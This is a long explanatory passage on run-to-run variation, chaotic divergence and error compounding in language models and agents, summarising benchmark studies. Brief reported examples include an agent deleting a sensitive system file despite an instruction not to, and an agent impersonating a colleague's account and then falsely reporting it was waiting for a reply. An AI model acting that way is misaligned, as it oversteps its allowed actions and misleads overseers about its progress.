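In the smallest model, changing the batch also altered the most probable tokens in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops, compared with 7 of the 192 repeating ones. The pairs separated at about the time expected from their exponents. For example, at an exponent of 0.3, a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁵ takes about 100 steps to reach 1%. When Jones kept the batches the same, all the runs were identical to the last bit.

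The contrast disappears in BF16, where rounding is so coarse that even the repeating loops separated within one or two steps. A user of an ordinary system therefore couldn't tell the two kinds of loop apart by running each one twice.

The effect on answers is also less clear. Jones ran Soft Thinking with Qwen2.5-7B on 256 school mathematics problems, in batches of 16 and then of 8, and 21% of the answers changed. When both runs received the same recorded soft tokens, only 6% changed, so most of the difference came from the feedback. But feeding back just the most probable token changed 17.6% of the answers, which is too close to 21% to show that averaging the tokens caused the changes. The model also solved at most 30% of the problems in this setup. Ordinary greedy reasoning solved 89%, and changing the batch size altered only 2.3% of its answers.

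Jones states that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context "is a different system" from the continuous loop, and one of the experiments supports this caution. When the 7-billion-weight model answered 4,000 multiplication problems in the ordinary way, it was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose continuous loop was chaotic. The gap disappeared once Jones accounted for the difficulty of the problems.

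### Loops that pull text together

Some generated text settles into repetition, which is the opposite of chaotic behavior. Farid, of Leo AI, had GPT-2 and Pythia-160M each continue 40 prompts for 320 tokens with greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 texts ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase or passage. Both models are small and old, but Farid cites work that also found loops in reasoning models, mostly at low temperatures.

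Repeated paraphrasing can have a similar effect. Farid describes work by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own output. The text settled into a cycle of alternating between two versions, even though random sampling should have kept disturbing it. When a system moves towards a cycle like this, small differences fade instead of growing.

Farid worked out how likely sampling is to break a repetition loop. As long as the text stays in the loop, one token continues it at each step, and every other token is an exit. If the best exit has a logit lower than that of the loop's own token by a gap Δ, and no other exit matters, the chance of leaving at that step is

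e^(−Δ/T) / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

At low temperatures this is close to e^(−Δ/T). The same formula describes how often random kicks knock a particle out of a valley. The gap Δ corresponds to the valley's depth, and the temperature T to the strength of the kicks.

The valley gets deeper while the text is in it, because every repetition gives the model more evidence that the text will repeat again. Farid measured the smallest gap in each cycle of GPT-2's loops. Inserting the median gaps into the formula shows how quickly the loop becomes hard to leave through its best exit:

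| Cycle of the loop | Median smallest gap | Chance of leaving at T = 0.5 | Chance of leaving at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 33% | 41% |
| 6 | 2.33 | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20 | 3.63 | 0.07% | 3% |

The gaps eventually stop growing, so sampling would always break the loop given unlimited time, but it often doesn't in texts of ordinary length. When Farid sampled 200 tokens at a time from GPT-2, 68% of the texts ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3 and 27% at 0.5, but none did at 0.9 or above.

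Loops show that differences between texts don't always grow, so an average growth rate for ordinary generation would have to include looping stretches as well as the sudden jumps. Chaos is still possible under other conditions. In Jones's experiments, a small change of temperature turned a repeating loop into a chaotic one. A model can also have several possible loops, so the starting text may still determine which one it enters.

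According to Farid, nobody has measured such a rate, although his overview cites Jaca and colleagues and Jones for measurements of divergence between nearby texts. This is consistent because Jaca and colleagues observed divergence without obtaining a reliable exponent, and Jones obtained exponents for a different system. Farid also found no studies of whether the boundaries between outcomes of generation are fractal, as they often are in chaotic systems.

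### Which of these systems are chaotic?

A single forward pass is sensitive, but not chaotic in the strict sense. It has a small, fixed number of steps, each following a different rule, so there is no long-run rate at which small differences grow. It can still enlarge a small difference many times over, and its response is erratic near the limits of the number format.

Continuous feedback is very probably chaotic at some settings. The system meets the conditions in the definition of chaos, and the measured exponents correctly predict when two runs will separate. There is still no mathematical proof, and the evidence comes from a single preprint, so an independent replication would be useful.

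The evidence does not establish that text generation is chaotic under greedy decoding. The texts diverge at a series of near ties between the most likely next tokens. Between these ties, differences stay constant or shrink for long stretches instead of growing exponentially at a steady rate. Varying the size of the perturbation over several orders of magnitude and measuring the delay before the texts first disagree would be a much better test than fitting exponential curves.

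The ordinary definition of chaos doesn't apply to sampled text, because sampling is a random process. We can still measure how sensitive it is by giving two runs the same random numbers. Suppose a perturbation raises the probability of one of two possible tokens from 70% to 70.1%. With shared random numbers, the two runs will choose different tokens about 0.1% of the time, compared with 42% for independent draws.

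## How soon do repeated agent runs diverge, and how different are their results?

An agent's text determines what it reads next. If a chatbot writes "Let me look" in one run and "Let me check" in another, the rest of the answer may still be much the same. In an agent, an equally small difference can lead to a different tool call, such as a search of one file instead of a whole folder. The tool then returns different information. Some tool calls, such as sending an email or paying an invoice, also have effects that the agent can't undo by changing what it writes next.

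Tool calls can also make runs converge again, because differently worded plans may lead to the same command. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which agents answered questions that required combining several facts. The agents produced only 2.0 to 4.2 different sequences of actions per ten runs, although the wording presumably differed nearly every time. Less consistent runs also failed more often, but hard questions may cause both the inconsistency and the failures.

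### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Besides pass@1 (one attempt succeeds) and pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds), researchers measure an agent's reliability with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent attempts each of N tasks m times and succeeds cᵢ times on task i, the estimates are

pass@k = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − C(m − cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(m, k)

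C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the formulas average over every possible group of k attempts. Suppose an agent attempts three tasks ten times each:

| Task | Successes | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 5 of 10 | 50% | 78% | 22% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 50% | 59% | 41% |

The three averages differ only because of task B. If the agent had instead solved every task five times out of ten, pass@1 would still be 50%, but pass@2 would be 78% and pass^2 only 22%.

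Pass@k is more useful when someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has reliable tests. Pass^k matters more when every attempt has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds.

### 60,000 attempts to fix software

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured these differences on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each solution. They tested three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The scaffolds were their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features. They ran each combination ten times at the model's default temperature and ten times at zero, which gave 60,000 trajectories.

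The table shows the average share of problems solved and the standard deviation between runs, in percentage points:

| Model | Scaffold | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
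| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setting. Someone who tests two agents once each therefore can't tell whether a lead of two or three points is real.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six combinations, because rounding still changes some tokens. A fault in one computer system probably doesn't explain this variation, since two of the models ran on the researchers' own processors and the third ran on its developer's commercial service.

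Some of the differences in the table are systematic. With nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its default temperature and 20.4% at zero, and its worst run at the default (28.8%) beat its best run at zero (21.4%). More runs would make both averages more precise but would not close this gap. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model. Repetition loops, which become more common at low temperatures, could also explain the gap, but the researchers did not test this. Devstral-2 scored about the same at both temperatures, but changing its scaffold moved its score by nearly 29 points.

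With R2E-Gym at its default temperature, DeepSWE-preview had a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. We can compare these with two extreme cases that have the same pass@1:

| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every problem has a 34.4% chance of success | 34.4% | 88% | 0.5% |
| Measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| The same problems succeed every time | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

In five attempts, the agent would on average solve about 15% of the problems every time, 37% some of the time and 47% never, so chance decides the outcome on more than a third of them. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts (pass@5) was 76.2% and the share solved every time (pass^5) was 49.1%, so the outcome depended on chance for 27%.

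Devstral-2 gained the most from retries with R2E-Gym at temperature zero, where five attempts raised its success rate by 24.9 points.

### After the first different token

Bjarnason and colleagues also found the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median position was token 5 of the agent's own text at the default temperature and token 56 at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at the default and token 32 at zero. These positions are very early in runs that contain many tool calls.

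How early the wording of repeated runs diverges is a poor predictor of how much their results will vary. Qwen3-32B's runs stayed identical more than three times as long at temperature zero as at a higher temperature, and its average score was the same, but its scores varied at least as much. At both temperatures the runs diverged near the start, so the model had plenty of time left to make different decisions.

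In one pair of Qwen3-32B runs at temperature zero, the task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that divides long lists into pages. The two runs were identical for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

The first run then searched a single file, whose location it had guessed correctly. It failed because it put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program's syntax. The second run searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

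Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite outcomes to the split at token 94, which is plausible, but two runs aren't enough to prove it. The first run also found the right file, and the mistake that made it fail came later, so another try from the same starting point might have succeeded. To measure the token's effect, one could restart the agent many times from each version of the sentence and compare the success rates, as Bigelow and colleagues did for ordinary text.

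### A flawed test can still reveal variation

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its value as a measure of programming ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, according to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, as well as evidence that leading models had memorised some of the official solutions.

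These faults don't by themselves explain why repeated runs differ, because all ten runs of an agent used the same problems and tests. With Qwen3-32B, for example, one run scored 21.4% and another 26.4%.

The faults in the tests could still affect the size of the variation. If a test rejects every correct solution, all runs fail and the problem looks stable. A test that accepts only one of two correct solutions adds variation, because some correct runs pass and others fail. The exact range of 2.2 to 6.0 points may therefore not apply to better tests.

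### Decisions that separate runs

An agent can earn very different scores when it repeats a task from the same starting state. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 106 office tasks in real business software, most of which took more than 100 steps. It reset the software to the same state before every run and gave partial credit for each correct result. On a task about a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 0, 6 and 19 of 28 points in three runs.

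Shi and colleagues trace such differences between runs to points where the agent chooses which application to open first, interprets an ambiguous form or decides whether to retry a failed step. An agent that uses 50 steps on an unproductive approach may not have enough left to recover.

In one of their tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had to record a company as a customer in an accounting program. It also entered the contact's first and last name on the form, so the program created an individual customer instead. The agent then attached all the later invoices and payments to this person. A balance report showed the expected amount next to both names, and the agent took this as confirmation that everything was correct.

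Creating the wrong customer record directly lost only one point, but four later checks worth nine points also failed because they looked for the company. Three other models created the right kind of customer but each failed at least one later check, so a correct choice where runs diverge may be necessary for success but not sufficient.

Some failures recur in every run. On an expense claim, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three runs, while Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10. Shi and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations. Across the four models they ran three times on the whole benchmark, the best of three attempts scored about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

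Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, more systematically identified where runs diverge in a working system that answers questions about product documentation. The agent decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. They asked it each of 739 questions ten times. It found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%.

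They then compared every pair of answers to the same question. Another language model judged that 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, or about 24%, differed in meaning. For each of these, they looked for the first step at which the two runs acted differently:

| First difference between the runs | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Which tools or document collections to use | 5.9% |
| Searches | 43.9% |
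| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
| Only the final text | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common difference was the number of searches in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of the pairs. For a question about usage reporting, for example, one run started with four searches and another with three.

Even when only the final text differed, the answers in 185 pairs contradicted each other on facts. For example, one run said users cannot reset a certain kind of test environment, while another said they can, with caution.

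These percentages depend on the similarity thresholds that Gupta and colleagues chose for deciding when two searches or two pieces of reasoning count as different. The first difference between two runs may not be the one that changed the answer. The researchers suggest making the number of searches depend only on the question, which would remove one source of variation, but they have not tested whether this would make the answers more consistent.

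### Repeated runs of 2026 models

The strongest models of 2026 still fail on tasks that they can solve, and two models with nearly the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested agents 20 times on each of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 |
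|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 10.9% |

The single-attempt scores of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differ by less than one point. But Astra passed some attempts and failed others on only 24% of the tasks, compared with 76% for Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 solved almost every task at least once, so it rarely lacked the ability to do so. Some of the variation may come from the simulated customer, another language model that could word its replies differently each time.

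The choice of measure can also reverse a comparison. Vrdoljak and colleagues at the freelancing company Toptal gave seven models 100 new programming tasks and ran each task five times. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra did (47 versus 36), but it earned full marks in all five runs on fewer tasks (nine versus 15). The researchers chose difficult tasks, which probably made five perfect runs rarer. They also replaced runs that hit a limit on steps or length, so the results leave out some failures.

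Their results also show that a model's total score can be steady even when its scores on individual tasks are not. Claude Fable 5.1 varied more than any other model within single tasks, with an average standard deviation of 16.9 points, but its total score was the steadiest, with a 95% interval of ±0.4 points for the variation between runs. Gains on some tasks cancelled losses on others, as they do between networks trained with different seeds. If the tasks vary independently, we would expect an interval of at least about ±1.5 points, so the ±0.4 is probably partly luck.

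The variation is often concentrated in a minority of tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes five repeated runs of 50 tasks in which the score on a typical task barely changed. An agent passed 24 of the tasks at least once, but only 12 of them every time. Repeats tended to score lower than a recorded success and higher than a recorded failure. We should expect this whenever luck affects results, because a recorded success is more likely than average to have been a lucky run.

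On some tests, the best models are quite consistent. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. Every model's pass@5 (the share of tasks solved in at least one of five runs) was between 85.4% and 92.3%, but pass^5 (the share solved in all five) ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass@1 and pass^5, whereas the small model GPT-5.4-mini lost 26.3. The ranking on this test mostly reflects how consistently the models solve tasks that nearly all of them can solve.

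A controlled environment may also make runs more repeatable. *ContractBench* (2026) used temperature zero, a simulated clock and fixed seeds for the other random elements. All three runs gave the same result in 86.6% of the combinations of model and task, including those where the model failed every time. Most of the remaining variation came from eight tasks in which timing mattered.

But a model that can solve a task may not solve it every time. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had a pass@3 (at least one success in three runs) of 96.5% on 17 programming tasks, but its pass^3 (success in all three runs) was only 77.1%.

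Very long tasks are expensive to repeat, so researchers usually have only a few runs of each. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a cyberattack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

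Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If both versions had the same success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it had improved, because no model had completed that attack before.

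Pass@k may be the measure that matters for an attack. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 83% of the time. A real attacker might get fewer attempts, because a failed one could alert the network's defenders.

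## Does the divergence keep growing as agent runs get longer?

Repeated runs of an agent usually diverge within a few dozen tokens, as Bjarnason and colleagues found in 60,000 trajectories. Whether a run of a thousand steps is much less predictable than a run of ten depends on what is measured. As runs get longer, they may take increasingly different paths, succeed less often, or produce a wider range of results, and each can happen without the others. Two runs might fix the same bug by completely different routes, and if a task is so long that every run fails, the results are all the same.

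Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of success over n steps is then 0.99ⁿ:

| Steps | Chance of success | Chance that two runs have different results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 17% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 37% | 46% |
| 300 | 5% | 9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 1.3% |

Success gets steadily rarer as runs get longer, but disagreement between runs peaks at 69 steps and then almost disappears. So neither an early split between two runs nor a falling success rate shows that the variance of results grows with length. Most claims that it does are based on one of these two observations. A direct test would measure the spread of results at several run lengths.

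### Going off course and coming back

The table assumes that an agent never recovers from an error. In practice, it may read an error message, notice that a test fails or find that a file is missing, and then correct its mistake. We can add this to the model by letting the agent be either on course or off course at each step. If it leaves the course with probability a and returns with probability r, the chance pₜ of being on course changes as follows:

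pₜ₊₁ = (1 − a)pₜ + r(1 − pₜ)

The chance that the agent is on course settles at r/(a + r), where departures and returns balance. With a = 1% and r = 5%, this is 0.05/0.06, or about 83%. For an agent that starts on course, the chance is 92% after 10 steps and 84% after 50, and it hardly changes after that.

The table keeps the 1% chance of leaving and varies only the chance of returning:

| Chance of returning, per step | On course after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
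|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 39% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 57% | 50% |
| 5% | 92% | 83% | 83% |
| 20% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The return rate therefore determines whether long runs almost always fail or settle at a steady level. It is hard to estimate from short tests, because the five agents look similar after 10 steps. In the long run, only the ratio of the two rates matters, so making the agent five times as likely to recover helps as much as making it one-fifth as likely to go wrong.

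With a 5% return rate, two runs may never follow the same path again. Each run alternates between stretches on course, averaging 100 steps, and stretches off course, averaging 20. But the share of time spent on course varies less between runs as they get longer. Its standard deviation is about 7 percentage points over 1,000 steps and 2 points over 10,000.

The model leaves out some important things. An agent can't take back a payment by returning to its plan, and it may run out of time while off course. The two rates may also change during a run, for example if the agent's own errors confuse it or the text becomes too long for it to use properly.

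### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve gives it a 50% chance of success, and defines the 80% horizon the same way. Task length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

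Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of this human time. Its success rate would then fall like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here t is the length of the task and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work would have a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord suggests that the success rate falls this way because a long task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task, as in the model without recovery. If so, agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

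If the proposal is right, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50% horizon, whatever the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon was 0.09 times the 50% horizon. If the failure rate were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, and the model would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks rather than 80%.

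These estimates are uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) has since expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR (2026) also describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. But a 20% cut to the 50% horizon alone would raise the ratio for Opus 4.5 only to 0.12.

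The mismatch also isn't limited to one model. METR's curve has a slope, β, which determines how quickly the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The ratio of the two horizons depends only on this slope:

T₈₀/T₅₀ = 2^(−ln 4/β)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, which implies a ratio of about 0.20. The ratio for Opus 4.5 corresponds to a β of about 0.4.

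### Why a low ratio doesn't reveal what happens within a run

A ratio below 0.32 means that success falls faster at first, and then more slowly, than it would with a constant failure rate. This could be because agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, rather than compounding their errors. Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length could also produce this pattern, even if the chance of failure doesn't change during a run.

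Suppose the agent has a half-life of 12 hours on 60% of tasks and 20 minutes on the other 40%, with a constant failure rate on each task. Across all tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at about 18.5 minutes and 50% at about 190 minutes, a ratio of 0.10. Most of the early failures come from the hard tasks. Once the agent has failed nearly all of those, only the easier tasks still affect the average, so the success rate falls more slowly.

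Results for GPT-5 suggest that difficulty does vary this much. METR, which normally runs each task six times, reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

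Ord had pointed out the problem of mixed difficulty in a footnote to the original proposal. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, the ratio is evidence against one constant failure rate for the whole set, but it can't rule out a constant rate on each individual task. METR's data record whether agents complete tasks of different lengths, but they don't show when a run went wrong.

The same limitation applies to a more flexible model. Hamilton (2026), in a blog post, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use to describe how long machines last:

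S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

The parameter λ sets the overall failure rate, and k describes how that rate changes over time. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. It was mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (Ord, February 2026) accepted this result and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

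The difference matters for long tasks. At four times the 50% horizon, a constant rate predicts 6% success, while a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 predicts 20%. Human success also falls more slowly than a constant rate allows. In the data that Ord first examined, people succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and still on more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A half-life of 1.5 hours would leave only 0.4%. (The paper gives 6.25%, apparently because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.)

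Hamilton suggests that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later. That is plausible, but k would also be low if people of different abilities attempted tasks of different difficulty. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are hard to separate in these data. METR's curve doesn't assume that agents fail at some rate per minute, yet it fits about as well as the Weibull curve, so we can't tell from these data which description is right.

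### Errors that lead to more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence for compounding. The researchers gave language models the knowledge and the plan they needed for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models became more likely to make mistakes when the text they were reading contained their own earlier errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The length of the text alone did not explain this effect.

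When one error makes later errors more likely, the results of different runs can spread further apart. Suppose, for example, that an agent makes an error on 1% of steps. Over 300 steps, it will make 3 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 between runs. Now suppose each error raises the error rate by another percentage point for the rest of the run. The average and the standard deviation both rise to about 19 errors. Some runs still have few errors because they happen to avoid an early one, while others make one at the start and get steadily worse.

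This growth can't continue forever, because an error rate can't exceed 100%. It would also be interrupted if the agent corrected its errors or started again with a clean text. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, making the model larger did not by itself reduce self-conditioning, but letting it reason before answering did. Current agents usually reason at length, so the effect may be weaker in them.

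Sinha and colleagues also point out that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly increase the length of tasks a model completes. If a run cannot recover from errors, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length at which half the runs succeed from 69 steps to 693. So even if errors compound, they don't set a fixed limit on how long a successful run can be.

### Weak chaos and short-lived beliefs

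In *World Model Science*, a May 2027 conference paper, Song and Cai followed errors through whole runs of puzzles, household tasks in a text-based world, searches for facts and customer service. At each step, they inferred from the agent's text and actions what it appeared to believe about the task, then compared this with the true state. In a simulated shop, for instance, they could check the agent's apparent beliefs about an order against the database.

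In the shop tasks, errors came in clusters. A model that treated errors as independent matched their average frequency but underestimated the clustering. A two-state model, in which an error tends to persist from one step to the next, fit better. This is the same kind of model as the one with departures and returns.

Song and Cai call a stretch of consecutive steps with a large error an avalanche and measure its size by adding up the errors. As they made a puzzle longer, the largest avalanche grew from 7 to 490. Part of this growth follows from the measure, so it is weaker evidence that errors get worse in long runs than it seems. If an agent makes one mistake and never corrects it, the avalanche grows with every step, even though the mistake stays the same.

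They also compared pairs of puzzle runs to see how fast a difference between them grows. The answer depended on the dependency depth, roughly the length of the chain of earlier results that a step relies on:

| Dependency depth | Steps until the difference stopped growing | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 10.3 | 1.91 |

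Runs differed far more when they relied on more than one layer of earlier results, but adding further layers had almost no effect. At every depth, the difference stopped growing within about 12 steps. This is good evidence that, in this puzzle, differences between runs stay bounded as the runs get longer.

Song and Cai describe the pattern as "weak chaos", because at depths of two or more a power law usually fitted the growth better than an exponential did. In a power law, doubling the number of steps multiplies the difference by a fixed factor, which is slower than the exponential growth of ordinary chaos. But the two fits differed by less than 0.7 on average on AIC, a standard score for comparing fits, and statisticians usually treat gaps below about 2 as negligible. The growth covered only about ten steps, so many curves would fit it. A bounded difference doesn't establish chaos either,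 since bounded noise also levels off.

Song and Cai used the household tasks to test whether agents get stuck in false beliefs, and found that they did not. Agents left a wrong state with probability 0.97 and a successful one with probability 0.82. If we treat these figures as chances per step, the recovery model puts the agent in the successful state only 54% of the time (0.97/(0.97 + 0.82)). An agent can therefore recover almost immediately and still perform badly because it soon leaves the successful state again.

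### Twenty imagined steps

Yi and Song (2027), in *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents*, tested more directly whether divergence grows over time. They gave the same model the same programming task through six harnesses (another name for agent scaffolds). For example, one harness blocked risky actions and another skipped expensive checks. The model then had to imagine between 1 and 20 further steps, updating its description of the situation at each step.

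They compared the final descriptions from each harness with those from a plain one. Their measure runs from 0 (identical) to 1 and combines beliefs about progress, the likely cause of failure, the rules of the task, numerical forecasts and the best next action. The middle column of the table shows the average difference. It neither doubled nor rose steadily as the number of steps increased from 1 to 20:

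| Imagined steps | Overall difference | Difference without rules and next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.22 |

The overall figure could hide growth, because the descriptions of the rules and the next action were almost completely different from the first step and could hardly diverge further. The last column leaves these out and keeps Yi and Song's relative weights for the other three parts. It varies more but doesn't rise steadily either. Only the divergence between numerical forecasts grew, from 0.04 at one step to 0.13 at twenty.

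This is only indirect evidence against steady growth. Yi and Song compared different harnesses rather than repeated runs with the same harness. The steps were also forecasts, whereas a real tool might have returned a surprising result that pushed two agents further apart, or an error message that brought them back to the same view. The experiment used only eight small programming tasks.

The differences in belief probably affect behaviour. Yi and Song sorted 840 pairs of steps by how much the beliefs about progress, failure and numbers differed. The two harnesses led to different types of next action in 28% of the pairs in the quarter with the smallest differences, compared with 60% in the quarter with the largest.

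### Where long runs fail

METR's tasks differ in many ways besides length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead lengthened tasks in a controlled way, either by adding necessary steps or by combining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 trajectories from agents that used websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The main comparison used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, which are well behind the best models of 2026.

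Success held up or declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply. The drop came after very few task extensions on websites, and later with operating systems and databases. The robots did worse as soon as their tasks got slightly longer.

Wang and colleagues explain the decline partly by small errors that compound over dependent steps. But in the model without recovery, a constant error rate makes success fall fastest at the start, when it is highest, and more slowly later. A plateau followed by a drop suggests instead that the chance of failure rises once a task passes a certain length, at least if each extension adds a similar number of steps. This seems to conflict with Hamilton's falling failure rates, but Hamilton compared different tasks, and mixed difficulty can make the rate appear to fall.

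Wang and colleagues found that planning mistakes and memory problems became more important as tasks got longer, which may explain the drop. In one example, an agent was told not to modify sensitive system files. Much later, it ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Such failures could be rare in short runs and then quite suddenly become common in longer ones.

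None of this shows that results spread more widely in long runs. In three of the four settings, the two models' scores moved closer together after the drop because both were low. The researchers ran each setting three times, which is too few to measure how the spread changes.

### What could bring a run back

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent that had many chances to recover from a mistake but didn't. In a simulated company, it had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", then sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply, and nothing forced it to check whether Alex had received the message.

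To find out how common such failures are, a language model was used to read 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median run went wrong 18% of the way through, and the error became visible after a further 67% of the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed. No agent mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on as before.

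Even when an agent or tool detected a problem, the response never fully removed the error. The agents typically made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the same problem came back in another form. In terms of the recovery model, these runs never returned despite many opportunities.

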